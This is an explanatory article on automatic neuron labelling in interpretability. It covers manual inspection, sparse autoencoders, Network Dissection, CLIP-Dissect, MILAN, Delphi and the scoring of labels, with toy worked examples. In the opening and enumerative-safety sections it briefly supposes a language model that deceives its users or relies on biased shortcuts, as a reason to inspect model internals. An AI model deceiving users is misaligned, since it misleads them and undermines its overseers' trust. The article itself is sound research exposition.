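# Automatic neuron labelling in explainable-AI tools: can it replace manual inspection?

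## What does inspecting a neural network by hand involve?

Automatic neuron labelling uses software to write a short description of what each small part of a neural network responds to. It belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Before such software existed, researchers did this by eye, one part at a time, and some still do.

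A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. An input, say a photograph or a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. The network turns that list into a second list, the second into a third, and so on until the last list gives the answer. Each stage is a layer, and each number in a layer comes from one neuron. In a common design, a neuron multiplies every number $x_1, x_2, \dots$ from the layer before by a weight of its own, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero:

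$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b)$$

The result $a$ is the neuron's activation for that input. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens (words or parts of words), and each neuron has one activation per token.

A training procedure adjusts a neural network's weights bit by bit to improve its outputs, so nobody decides in advance what any neuron will respond to. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases don't understand the mechanisms it produces. Developers would like to understand them so that they could monitor a model for signs of dangerous behaviour, alter it more precisely, or predict what it will do in untested situations. Reading the outputs may not be enough for this. OpenAI, which published an early labelling system for language models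 in 2023, gave the example of a model that relies on biased shortcuts or deceives its users, either of which could be hard to spot from its text alone.

Single neurons are the obvious place to start. If a neuron activates strongly on photographs of lamps and barely on anything else, "lamp" is a reasonable guess at its role. That could help explain why the network goes on to classify a photograph as a bedroom.

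### One study, step by step

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) examined a network that sorts photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms, bookstores and art galleries. Its 2.4 million training images were labelled only by scene. The researchers wanted to know whether some neurons had learned to respond to particular objects anyway.

The researchers first ran about 200,000 images through the network and recorded the activations. For each neuron, they kept the images with the highest activation as its top examples. A photograph of a bedroom contains many things, so they also had to find which part of each image mattered. They covered a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, ran the image again, moved the patch by three pixels, and repeated this until they had about 5,000 altered copies of each image. If covering a spot changed the activation a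 lot, the neuron was responding to something there. They then cut each top example down to the relevant region.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then looked at 60 cropped images for one neuron and described in their own words what the images had in common. They marked the images that didn't fit and sorted their description into one of six types, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. Each batch also contained three decoys, images with strongly negative scores for that neuron, which workers had to reject before they could submit the task.

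A neuron's precision was the percentage of its most strongly activating images that fitted the worker's description. The description "legs" had a precision of 96% for one neuron, and "dinner table" had 60% for another. Around 60% of the neurons in each layer had a precision above 75%. For the rest, at least a quarter of the images did not fit the description.

A guess based on top examples needs to be tested on other inputs. Zhou and colleagues used 8,220 images from the SUN collection, in which people had already outlined and named the objects. They matched the workers' words to SUN's object names by hand, then measured how closely the region where a neuron was active coincided with the outlined object. For many neurons, the match was very close. In one late layer of 256 neurons, 15 responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different kind. Another 115 did not detect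 objects. Some of the test images may not have been new, because more than half of the 200,000 images used to find the top examples also came from SUN.

What remains at the end of all this is a line of text beside a number, such as "unit 13: lamps". That line is the neuron's label. (Papers also call it an explanation or a description.)

Testing can go much further than this. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied a family of neurons in an image classifier called InceptionV1 and guessed that each one detects curves at a particular angle. They offered seven arguments for the guess:

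- An image computed from scratch to raise the neuron's activation shows curves.
- The photographs with the highest activations contain curves at the expected angle, and those with middling activations contain worse curves or curves at a slightly wrong angle.
- Artificial curves, drawn at many angles and degrees of bend, produce a response only near the expected angle. Straight lines and sharp corners produce little.
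- As a photograph rotates, one neuron's activation fades and that of its neighbour in the family rises.
- The weights leading into the neuron spell out a recognisable method for finding curves.
- The later neurons that draw on it respond to circles, spirals and other things with curves in them.
- Weights that the researchers set by hand, following their own account of the method, largely reproduce the original neuron's behaviour.

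Even then, they did not rule out that something else, on rare occasions, also activates these neurons. This was one family of neurons in one network, and the essay is based on what its authors describe as thousands of hours of such study.

Manual inspection therefore involves two jobs. Naming the theme of 60 pictures is quick, and people with no training in the field can do it. Checking whether the name is right is slow, and the Olah group's tests required people who could read weights and design experiments. Researchers have often skipped the second job. Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers commonly treat hypotheses about a component as conclusions, and insist that any description is only a candidate until someone has tested it.

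### Neurons with several meanings

The procedure relies on the top examples having something in common, which they sometimes don't. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. They looked for a common element, perhaps something sleek or shiny, but found none. An image computed to activate the neuron contains whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts side by side. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. They disagree about how common these neurons are, but polysemantic neurons make connections harder to follow as well as making labelling harder. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a researcher tracing the connection has 25 combinations to disentangle.

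Olah and colleagues suspect that networks end up this way because it saves space. They found a clean car detector in one layer of InceptionV1, but the next layer spreads its output over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, so later layers can still distinguish the two. Storing a feature such as "car" this way, without using a whole neuron for it, is called superposition.

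If that is right, the meaning lies in combinations of neurons. Suppose cars activate neurons 3 and 8, while dogs activate neurons 3 and 11. Neuron 3 alone doesn't distinguish cars from dogs, but neurons 3 and 8 together indicate a car. Researchers call such a pattern a feature. It is a fixed weighting of the neurons in a layer, which defines a direction in the layer's activations. Like a neuron, a feature has an activation for each input, and a person can inspect it in the same way, so "unit" here means either.

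The difficulty is to find the patterns, and the most popular tool for that is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network that researchers train on the activations of the first. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives a compact definition. Let $h$ be the list of $D$ activations in a layer. The SAE converts it into a much longer list $z$ of $K$ numbers, one per feature, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$. In its simplest form:

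$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d, \qquad K \gg D$$

Training pushes the copy $\hat{h}$ towards the original $h$ and pushes most of the numbers in $z$ to zero. The SAE therefore has to describe each input with a small fraction of the features in a large dictionary, and researchers hope that a feature that is rarely active will stand for one thing. Neuronpedia's public page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* describes one SAE for a small Google language model. The SAE's dictionary holds 16,384 features, and on average about 80 of them are active at once.

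An SAE's features are unnamed, numbered columns in a matrix, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) observes that each one still needs an interpretation in ordinary language. Using an SAE to address polysemantic neurons also leaves several times more items to inspect. In Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, a layer of 512 neurons became more than 4,000 features.

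### How many units there are

GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019 that is tiny by current standards, has 307,200 neurons. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the documentation for a set of SAEs from December 2025, lists dictionary sizes from about 16,000 to a million features and recommends mid-range sizes, up to 262,144, for most purposes. Each SAE covers one point in one layer, and Google trained them at three points in every layer of its Gemma 3 models.

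Had a research team wanted to show people 60 top examples for each unit, as Zhou and colleagues did, the reading would have come to this:

| Units to inspect | Number of units | Top examples to look at |
|---|---|---|
| One late layer of the scene network | 256 | 15,360 |
| A small SAE | 16,384 | 983,040 |
| A large SAE | 262,144 | 15,728,640 |
| All neurons of GPT-2 XL | 307,200 | 18,432,000 |

That is the quick half of the job, without any of the tests that Olah and colleagues ran on their curve detectors.

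Someone with a narrow question may need only a dozen of these labels, but finding the right dozen is hard when nobody has looked at the rest. Some researchers want the full list. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) mentions an "ambitious dream" called enumerative safety, in which a complete and intelligible list of a model's features would guarantee that the model will not do something dangerous, such as deceive people. That guarantee would require every unit to be labelled.

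### What a tool lacks without labels

Most people who look inside models now use an analysis tool, which is software for exploring, debugging or auditing a model's internals. In papers on explainable AI (XAI), these tools are also called toolkits. Visitors to the site of Neuronpedia, a widely used tool, can browse the features of many published SAEs, trace how parts of a model affect one another, and increase a feature's activation to see how the model's text changes, which is an example of an intervention.

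Every unit in such a tool has an index number that carries no meaning. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes feature 122774 in an SAE with about 131,000 features. The feature was most active on the English words "living room" and inactive on French text, but feature 122775 could concern anything. With only index numbers, a user can enter a sentence, get a list of active features, and study the top examples for each one. To find out whether any feature relates to a particular idea, such as medical advice, the user has to open features until she finds one that does, or guess at sentences that might activate it.

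### The proposed remedy

A labelling pipeline replaces the human inspector with software at every step, from collecting a unit's activations to writing and scoring its label. OpenAI, which remarked that inspection by people "doesn't scale well", used its model GPT-4 to do this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. For image networks, Zhou and colleagues had used crowd workers in their patch-covering procedure, which Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023) call labour-intensive. In *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues kept the procedure but replaced the workers with AI models, and they say the result works "without requiring human intervention".

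Automatic labelling involves two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that it is practical to label every unit. OpenAI's release largely supports this, although the company admitted that the procedure took a lot of computing. The second is that users can rely on the labels. By OpenAI's own account, the vast majority of its labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had a label that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) put the most confident of these labels through stricter tests and still found high error rates, with little or no sign that the neurons had the causal role the labels implied. These results show that a tool can label every neuron and still label most of them poorly, but they don't settle how good labels are today, because much stronger models can now write them.

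To test their labels, Zhao and colleagues asked five people to describe the top examples, then compared the pipeline's labels with those descriptions. They no longer needed people to produce the labels, but still used human judgement to check them. Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, tried to automate the checking too. Their software generates new pictures of whatever the label names and pictures of closely related things, then checks whether the neuron's activation is higher on the first set.

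## How does a pipeline label a neuron without a person?

Every labelling pipeline starts as Zhou and colleagues did, by running a dataset through the network and recording how strongly each unit activates on each input. It then turns those numbers into words, and the methods differ in where the words come from. The oldest pipelines pick a label from a list of concepts that people have already marked in pictures. Later ones accept any list of words, and many current ones have a language model write a phrase.

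### Matching against concepts that people have marked

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the crowd workers who described each neuron's top examples with a collection of pictures called Broden. People had already outlined the contents of most of these pictures for earlier projects, and Broden merges their annotations into one vocabulary of more than a thousand concepts, including 584 objects, 234 parts of objects, 32 materials and 11 colours.

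Image networks of the usual kind apply each neuron at many positions in a picture, so one neuron produces a coarse grid of activations per picture. For each neuron, the pipeline does the following:

1. It runs every Broden picture through the network and collects the neuron's grids.
2. It finds the threshold that only 0.5% of the neuron's activations exceed.
3. It enlarges each grid to the size of its picture and marks the pixels above the threshold.
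4. It measures how closely the marked pixels coincide with the outlines of each concept.

The measure in step 4 is called intersection over union (IoU). For neuron $k$ and concept $c$, let $M_k(x)$ be the pixels of picture $x$ where the neuron is active, and let $L_c(x)$ be the pixels that belong to the concept. Then

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

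The top line counts the pixels that are in both sets, and the bottom line counts those in at least one. A perfect match scores 1. The neuron's label is the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since the overlap only has to be more than 4% of the combined area. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold affected how many neurons received a label but not how the networks ranked.

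A toy example shows the arithmetic. To keep it small, treat each picture as a single pixel, which either contains a concept or doesn't.

| Picture | Activation | Lamp? | Bed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bedroom with a lamp by the bed | 9 | yes | yes |
| 2. Hotel room with a bed and two lamps | 8 | yes | yes |
| 3. Desk with a lamp | 6 | yes | no |
| 4. Bed under a window | 2 | no | yes |
| 5. Living room with a small lamp in a corner | 1 | yes | no |
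| 6. Beach | 0 | no | no |

With a threshold of 5, the neuron is active on pictures 1, 2 and 3. All three contain a lamp, and so does picture 5, so the IoU for "lamp" is 3/4 = 0.75. Two pictures both activate the neuron and contain a bed, and four do at least one of these, so the IoU for "bed" is 2/4 = 0.5. The pipeline labels the neuron "lamp" because that word has the higher IoU.

If the threshold rises to 7, only pictures 1 and 2 count as active. "Lamp" drops to 2/4 = 0.5 and "bed" rises to 2/3 = 0.67, so the label becomes "bed" even though the neuron has not changed.

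Bau and colleagues checked their labels with human raters, who saw 15 pictures per neuron and decided whether the label described most of the highlighted patches. The comparison covered only neurons that people had been able to interpret. In the last convolutional layer of one network, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden had too few words for the simple colours and textures that matter there. For one neuron, the pipeline chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

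They also tested whether single neurons were worth labelling. They replaced the 256 neurons of one layer with random mixtures of them, which loses no information. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. So although some neurons are polysemantic, the neurons in that layer were much easier to name than arbitrary directions.

The main weakness of *Network Dissection* is its limited vocabulary. A neuron that responds to something that isn't in Broden gets a poor label or none, and adding a concept means outlining it in a set of pictures. A 2020 version took its outlines from a segmentation model (a network trained to outline objects), but people had to annotate that model's training pictures.

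### Matching against any list of words

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for outlines. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that other researchers had trained on captioned pictures. One network converts a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Training made the embeddings of matching pictures and captions similar, so CLIP can estimate how well any word fits any picture.

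The pipeline takes the network to be labelled, a set of unannotated pictures, and a list of words. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP computes the similarity between each picture and each word, which gives a table with one row per picture and one column per word. The pipeline also averages the neuron's grid of activations into one number per picture. It then picks the word whose column best matches these averages.

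The accuracy of the labels depends heavily on how "best matches" is defined. Oikarinen and Weng compared four definitions on the final layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, using its class names as the word list. Each of the 1,000 neurons in that layer stands for one class, so the right label is known. Cosine similarity, a standard way of comparing two lists of numbers, gave the right name for 16% of the neurons, while the definition the researchers adopted did so for 95%. They suspect that cosine similarity gives too much weight to pictures that barely activate the neuron.

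That definition builds on a score called weighted pointwise mutual information. If $B_k$ is the set of pictures that activate neuron $k$ most, the score of a word $t$ is

$$\mathrm{score}(t) = \sum_{x \in B_k} \log p(t \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \log p(t)$$

For each picture $x$, CLIP divides a total of 1 among the words on the list, and $p(t \mid x)$ is the share given to word $t$. The term $p(t)$ is how well the word fits, on average, the top pictures of the layer's neurons. Subtracting it penalises words that would suit almost any neuron, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

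Take the toy neuron again, with "lamp" and "bed" as the whole word list. A bed fills more of a bedroom picture than a lamp does, so suppose that CLIP gives "bed" a share of 0.6 and "lamp" 0.4 for pictures 1 and 2. For the desk in picture 3, it gives "lamp" 0.9 and "bed" 0.1. Suppose too that both words are equally common across the layer, so the penalty is the same for each. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the shares:

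- lamp: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144
- bed: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036

"Lamp" scores highest because of the desk. With only the top two pictures, "lamp" scores 0.16 and "bed" scores 0.36, so the label changes to "bed", as it did under IoU.

Oikarinen and Weng softened this dependence on the cut-off. In their final version, each picture has a weight $w$, which falls from 0.998 for the top picture to 0.97 for the hundredth and is zero for the rest. Each picture contributes $\log(1 + w(p(t \mid x) - 1))$ to the score. In the original score, one top picture with a share close to zero can rule out a word that fits all the others. The softened score limits the penalty to about 6.2 for the top picture and 3.5 for the hundredth, so a word can still be chosen if a few pictures don't fit it.

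In the CLIP-Dissect paper's own evaluation of 500 random neurons, the labels were a good match for 65.5% on average. The method can also name things that appear in none of the pictures it uses. The CIFAR-100 picture collection contains no birds, yet CLIP-Dissect used it to name the right bird species for 22 of 59 final-layer neurons, including two kinds of heron. The pictures that most activated the two heron neurons were of dolphins and dinosaurs. This ability is useful, but it means a label can name something that nobody has seen activate the neuron.

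The method has other limits. It ignores where in the picture the neuron is active, which makes simple patterns harder to identify. A single word isn't enough to describe some neurons. The method also depends on what CLIP has learned, and Oikarinen and Weng warn that it may fail on specialised material such as astronomical images.

### Adding pictures that do not activate the neuron

A neuron's top examples often share more than one feature. Pictures of spiders' webs usually include spiders, so a pipeline can easily label a neuron that responds to webs "spider". In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by adding contrasting pictures. For each top example, their pipeline looks through the pictures in the dataset that activate the neuron less than average and uses CLIP to find the most similar one. The features the two pictures share are unlikely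 to be what activates the neuron.

The pipeline then removes the shared part. Let $\phi(x^+)$ be the embedding of a top picture and $\phi(x^-)$ that of its contrasting picture, both scaled to length 1. The adjusted embedding is

$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma \,\langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-) \rangle\, \phi(x^-)$$

where the angle brackets stand for the similarity between the two embeddings and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove. The pipeline adds up the adjusted embeddings of all the top pictures, giving more weight to those with higher activations, and picks the word whose embedding is most similar to the total.

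In the toy example, a natural contrast for picture 1 is picture 4, which also shows a bed but has an activation of 2, below the average of 4.3. Suppose embeddings had only two entries, the first for "bed" and the second for "lamp", and that picture 1 were (0.8, 0.6) and picture 4 were (1, 0). Their similarity is 0.8, so with $\gamma = 1$ the pipeline subtracts (0.8, 0) from picture 1, which leaves (0, 0.6). This removes "bed", which was the larger entry, and leaves only "lamp".

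The older methods labelled the web neuron "spider" or "garden spider", while the contrastive method labelled it "spider web". One of the five pictures that activated the neuron most showed a web with no spider, which supports "spider web". The average gains were smaller than this example suggests. Bouanani and colleagues used an image generator to draw each label and measured how strongly the drawings activated the neuron, as a share of its maximum. For ResNet-50, the average was 31% with CLIP-Dissect's labels and 34% with the contrastive method's.

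Subtracting too much can make the label worse. For a feature that responds to elephants, the contrasting pictures showed other animals in the same habitat. Subtracting what the two sets shared removed most of the "animal" part, and the pipeline labelled the feature "elephant tree", a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the label was "African elephant". Full subtraction also did badly on photographs of skin lesions, where the two sets were so alike that it removed much of the useful information. A user therefore has to choose $\gamma$, and the best value varies with the pictures.

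In 2026, Bouanani and colleagues still compared their method with CLIP-Dissect, among others, but not with *Network Dissection*, which now matters mainly as the origin of the approach.

The same researchers also extended the word list automatically. They gave a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, a grid of nine top pictures and a grid of nine contrasting ones, and asked for concepts present in the first grid but absent from the second. With three suggestions for each of 200 features, this produced 529 different labels on average, compared with 390 when the models were given only the top pictures. Adding the suggestions to the word list improved the labels from every method tested on ordinary photographs, as scored by the image-generator measure.

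### Writing captions

Some neurons need a phrase that no ordinary word list would contain, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, a system that writes such phrases. It takes the 15 pictures that activate a neuron most, with the active regions marked, and describes what the regions have in common.

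Existing captioning models described one whole picture at a time, so the researchers had to collect training data for the new task. They went back to Mechanical Turk, where three workers described the top regions of each of about 20,000 units from seven networks, producing 60,000 descriptions in all.

The researchers trained two models on this material. One estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would write description $d$ for the set of regions $E$. The other estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would write $d$ for any neuron at all. MILAN looks for the description with the highest value of

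$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

This is the same trade-off that CLIP-Dissect makes, applied to sentences. Without the second term, the system would favour vague descriptions that suit many neurons. At full strength, the term produced garbled sentences because it penalised words like "the", which are probable everywhere. The researchers chose $\lambda = 0.2$. Scoring every possible sentence is impossible, so the captioning model proposes 50 candidates and the formula ranks them.

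MILAN's labels can be wrong, incomplete or vague. It described brass instruments as noodle dishes, left out the cupcakes for a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, and sometimes used phrases like "similar color patterns". It was also less reliable on networks it had not trained on. The researchers measured its agreement with human descriptions using a score that compares the meaning of two texts. On two image generators, the agreement was about 0.5 when MILAN had trained on other neurons from the same generator, but 0.34 when it had trained only on classifiers.

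MILAN labels a new neuron without a person, but it first needed 60,000 descriptions written by people. General vision-language models have since removed the need for those descriptions, and Bouanani and colleagues used models with no special training for the task.

### Asking a language model

If a neuron's top examples are text, a language model can read them and describe them directly. In an OpenAI project, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used this method to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, as reported in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 was the explainer, the model that writes the label.

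Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), who worked with OpenAI's code, describe the procedure in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. The pipeline ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL and kept the five with the highest activations for each neuron. GPT-4 received these excerpts, along with a few worked examples from other neurons, and completed the pattern with a short description. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) instead give 50,000 inputs and a top 20 in their class notes, *Automated Interpretability*.

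In OpenAI's prompt, every token had a line to itself, followed by a tab and its activation. The phrase "he was over the moon" would look something like this:

| Token | Activation |
|---|---|
| he | 0 |
| was | 0 |
| over | 5 |
| the | 6 |
| moon | 9 |

This format contains all the information, but it is hard to read as a sentence. Lee and colleagues found that it also used four times as many tokens as the text, so they tried four simpler formats. One kept the excerpt as normal text and put square brackets around the most active tokens. Another left the text unmarked and listed those tokens underneath. A third did both, and the last one added the tokens' activations. The average prompt shrank from 2,338 tokens to between 886 and 1,360.

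Delphi, the pipeline that Paulo and colleagues introduced in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, uses a similar format for the features of SAEs. It collects activations over 10 million tokens of text and shows the explainer 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each. The explainer in most of their experiments was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. The example above becomes:

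`he was <<over the moon>>`

followed by a list of the marked tokens and their activations. The instructions ask for a short description of the pattern and tell the explainer to skip uninformative examples, not to mention the markers, and not to list several possible interpretations. In one of the worked examples, a set of excerpts with marked idioms leads to the label "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".

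Paulo and colleagues also tried prompting the explainer to reason step by step before giving a label. This took much longer and hardly changed label quality, so they left it out of their main experiments.

### Why the top examples are not enough

OpenAI's pipeline showed GPT-4 only the excerpts that activated a neuron most strongly. Delphi instead samples across the whole range of activations. It can pick activating excerpts at random, or sort them by strength into ten equal groups and take some from each.

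For one feature in a Google model, an explainer that saw only the examples with the strongest activations described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects, as in chemistry or computing. When it saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, it also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the name of a television character. The feature apparently responds to a string of letters as well as to an idea, which wasn't clear from the strongest examples. The pipeline grades a label by giving it to a second model and measuring how well that model tells excerpts that activate the feature from excerpts that don't. On this detection score, where guessing gives about 0.5, the narrow label scored 0.74 and the broad one 0.93.

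Using only the top examples can also produce the better label. Another feature responds to descriptions of food, and the explainer labelled it as such from the top examples. When given examples from the whole range, it produced a vague label about words that come before or after prepositions and articles. That label scored 0.54, while the one based on top examples scored 0.89.

Across several hundred features, the median detection score was 0.74 for labels based on examples from the whole activation range and 0.72 for labels based on top examples only. Some individual features showed much larger differences, in both directions. Wider sampling is still the better default, because a person who comes across a feature in ordinary text will mostly see it at strengths below its top tenth, where labels based on top examples did worse.

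Atkinson and Feucht report that strongly activating examples worked better for OpenAI than random ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict Delphi's result, because Delphi's random sample contains only excerpts in which the feature is active. An excerpt chosen without that restriction usually doesn't activate the neuron much, so it gives the explainer little information.

Labels written in a single pass are still common. Paulo and colleagues released theirs for several SAEs through Neuronpedia, and *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses such labels as the baseline for AI agents that run their own experiments. Delphi can also label a feature by its effect on the model's output, without looking for a pattern in the input.

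In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) argue that free-text labels can be vague and inconsistent, so people then have to relabel features by hand. Their explainer instead writes labels in a structured language with fixed building blocks. These labels were as accurate as ordinary sentences, and were shorter and more consistent.

### Choices that come before the label

Someone has to set up each of these pipelines. A poor choice of dataset or prompt affects the labels of every neuron in the network, whereas a mistake in inspecting one neuron by hand affects only that neuron's label.

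The dataset limits what a label can distinguish. If pictures 3, 4 and 5 are removed from the toy example, "lamp" and "bed" both have an IoU of 1, and no formula or explainer can separate them, because every remaining picture with a lamp also has a bed. In a text dataset, some features may never activate, which leaves nothing to label. In one SAE with about 131,000 features, 15% never activated in the 10 million tokens that Delphi used, compared with only 1% in a different text collection closer to the SAE's training data. Paulo and colleagues also expect Delphi to miss features that depend on a longer stretch of text than its 32-token excerpts.

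The word list has a more obvious effect. If it contains "bed" but not "lamp", the toy neuron will be labelled "bed" however clearly it responds to lamps. This helps explain CLIP-Dissect's 95% success rate in the test on ResNet-50, where the list contained only the 1,000 correct answers. With a list of common English words, its labels were often related to the right answer but didn't match it. Nobody has a list of correct answers for neurons in the middle of a network.

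Several researchers have measured how much such choices matter:

| Choice | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset (Oikarinen and Weng) | ImageNet or CIFAR-100 pictures | Similarity to the correct name: 0.53 or 0.37 |
| Word list (Oikarinen and Weng) | 20,000 or 3,000 common words | Similarity to the correct name: 0.53 or 0.42 |
| Number of examples (Paulo and colleagues) | 40 or 10 excerpts | Median detection score: 0.74 or 0.71 |
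| Prompt, with GPT-3.5 (Lee and colleagues) | Plain text plus a list of active tokens, or OpenAI's format | Human rating out of 5: 4.3 or 3.5 |
| Prompt, with GPT-4 (Lee and colleagues) | The same two formats | Human rating out of 5: 4.4 or 4.4 |
| Explainer (Paulo and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 with 70 or 8 billion parameters | Median detection score: 0.74 or 0.70 |

The scales differ, so the rows can't be ranked. The two prompt rows are the most encouraging for automation. A clumsy format made GPT-3.5's labels much worse but made no clear difference to GPT-4's. The raters were five of the paper's authors, though they did not know which format had produced each label. Today's explainers are much stronger than GPT-4 was in 2023, so prompt layout probably matters less now.

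A better explainer may not help as much as the other choices. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model than Llama 3.1 70B, raised the median detection score by only 0.01, to 0.75, though they had tuned their prompt for Llama. Using 60 excerpts instead of 40 did not help either. If the excerpts don't include "Buffy", the explainer has no evidence that the feature responds to it.

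## How does the pipeline grade its own labels, and what do the grades leave out?

A pipeline that labels hundreds of thousands of units will mislabel many of them, so users need a way to tell which labels to trust. Most pipelines therefore score each label as soon as they generate it. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found that nearly all scoring procedures, despite looking very different, compare the same two lists. One list contains the unit's activation on each input in a dataset, and the other contains a judgement of whether the label fits each input. The judgements can come from people, an annotated dataset or a model. The inputs should not include the examples the label was based on, because the label will tend to fit those.

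A label can fail this comparison by being too broad or too narrow. Let $A$ be the inputs that activate the unit and $C$ the inputs that the label fits. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}$$

Recall is the share of activating inputs that the label fits. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

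| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron fires on pets, the label "animal" has perfect recall because every pet is an animal, and "cat" has perfect precision because every cat is a pet. Intersection over union (IoU), the overlap measure from *Network Dissection*, is highest for the right label, "pet". Researchers often check a label by showing people the neuron's top examples and asking whether the label fits them. This measures only recall, so "animal" would score as well as "pet".

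### Scoring a label on existing texts

OpenAI scored its GPT-2 XL labels by simulation. A scorer reads the label and a text, then predicts the unit's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $p_i$ and the real ones $a_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(p_i - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar p$ are the average activation and the average prediction. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated.

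Take the feature that responds to "over the moon", and suppose that two labels are competing for it. The predictions below are invented.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "positive idioms" | Predicted from "the moon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| was | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| over | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| the | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| moon | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| astronauts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
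| moon | 0 | 0 | 10 |

On the first five tokens, the right label, "positive idioms", scores 0.98, and the wrong label, "the moon", scores 0.71, which is high for a wrong label. With the phrase about astronauts added, the right label scores 0.99 and the wrong one drops to 0.37. The scores depend heavily on whether the test includes texts that fit the label without activating the feature.

Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of the field, describe simulation as the most widespread automatic test and list eleven studies that used it. It is also expensive, because the scorer has to predict a number for every token. Delphi has cheaper alternatives:

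- **Detection**, which produced the scores in the previous section, needs only one yes-or-no answer per text.
- **Fuzzing** tests whether the label identifies the right part of a text. Some texts have markers around the tokens that really activate the feature, as in `he was <<over the moon>>`, and others have them in the wrong place, as in `<<he was>> over the moon`. The scorer decides which texts have correct markers.
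- **Embedding score** needs no answers from a language model. The label does well if its embedding is more similar to those of the activating texts than to those of the others. This is cheap, but a label and a text can be similar in topic without the label being right.

### Generating inputs from the label

Another way to test a label is to create inputs that fit it and see whether they activate the neuron. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024), short for "concept synthesis", does this for image networks. It gives the label to an image generator as a prompt, runs the resulting pictures through the network, and compares the neuron's activations with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs.

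They use two measures. The first, called AUC, takes every possible pair of one generated picture and one control picture, and reports the share of pairs in which the generated picture has the higher activation. Guessing gives 0.5. The second, mean activation difference (MAD), is the gap between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation $s$ of the control activations:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar a_{\text{generated}} - \bar a_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{control}}}$$

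Kopf and colleagues tested CoSy on output neurons, whose correct labels are known. For the image classifier ResNet18, the correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 and a MAD of 6.46, compared with 0.47 and −0.11 for randomly chosen names. CoSy can therefore distinguish a correct label from a random one, at least for output neurons.

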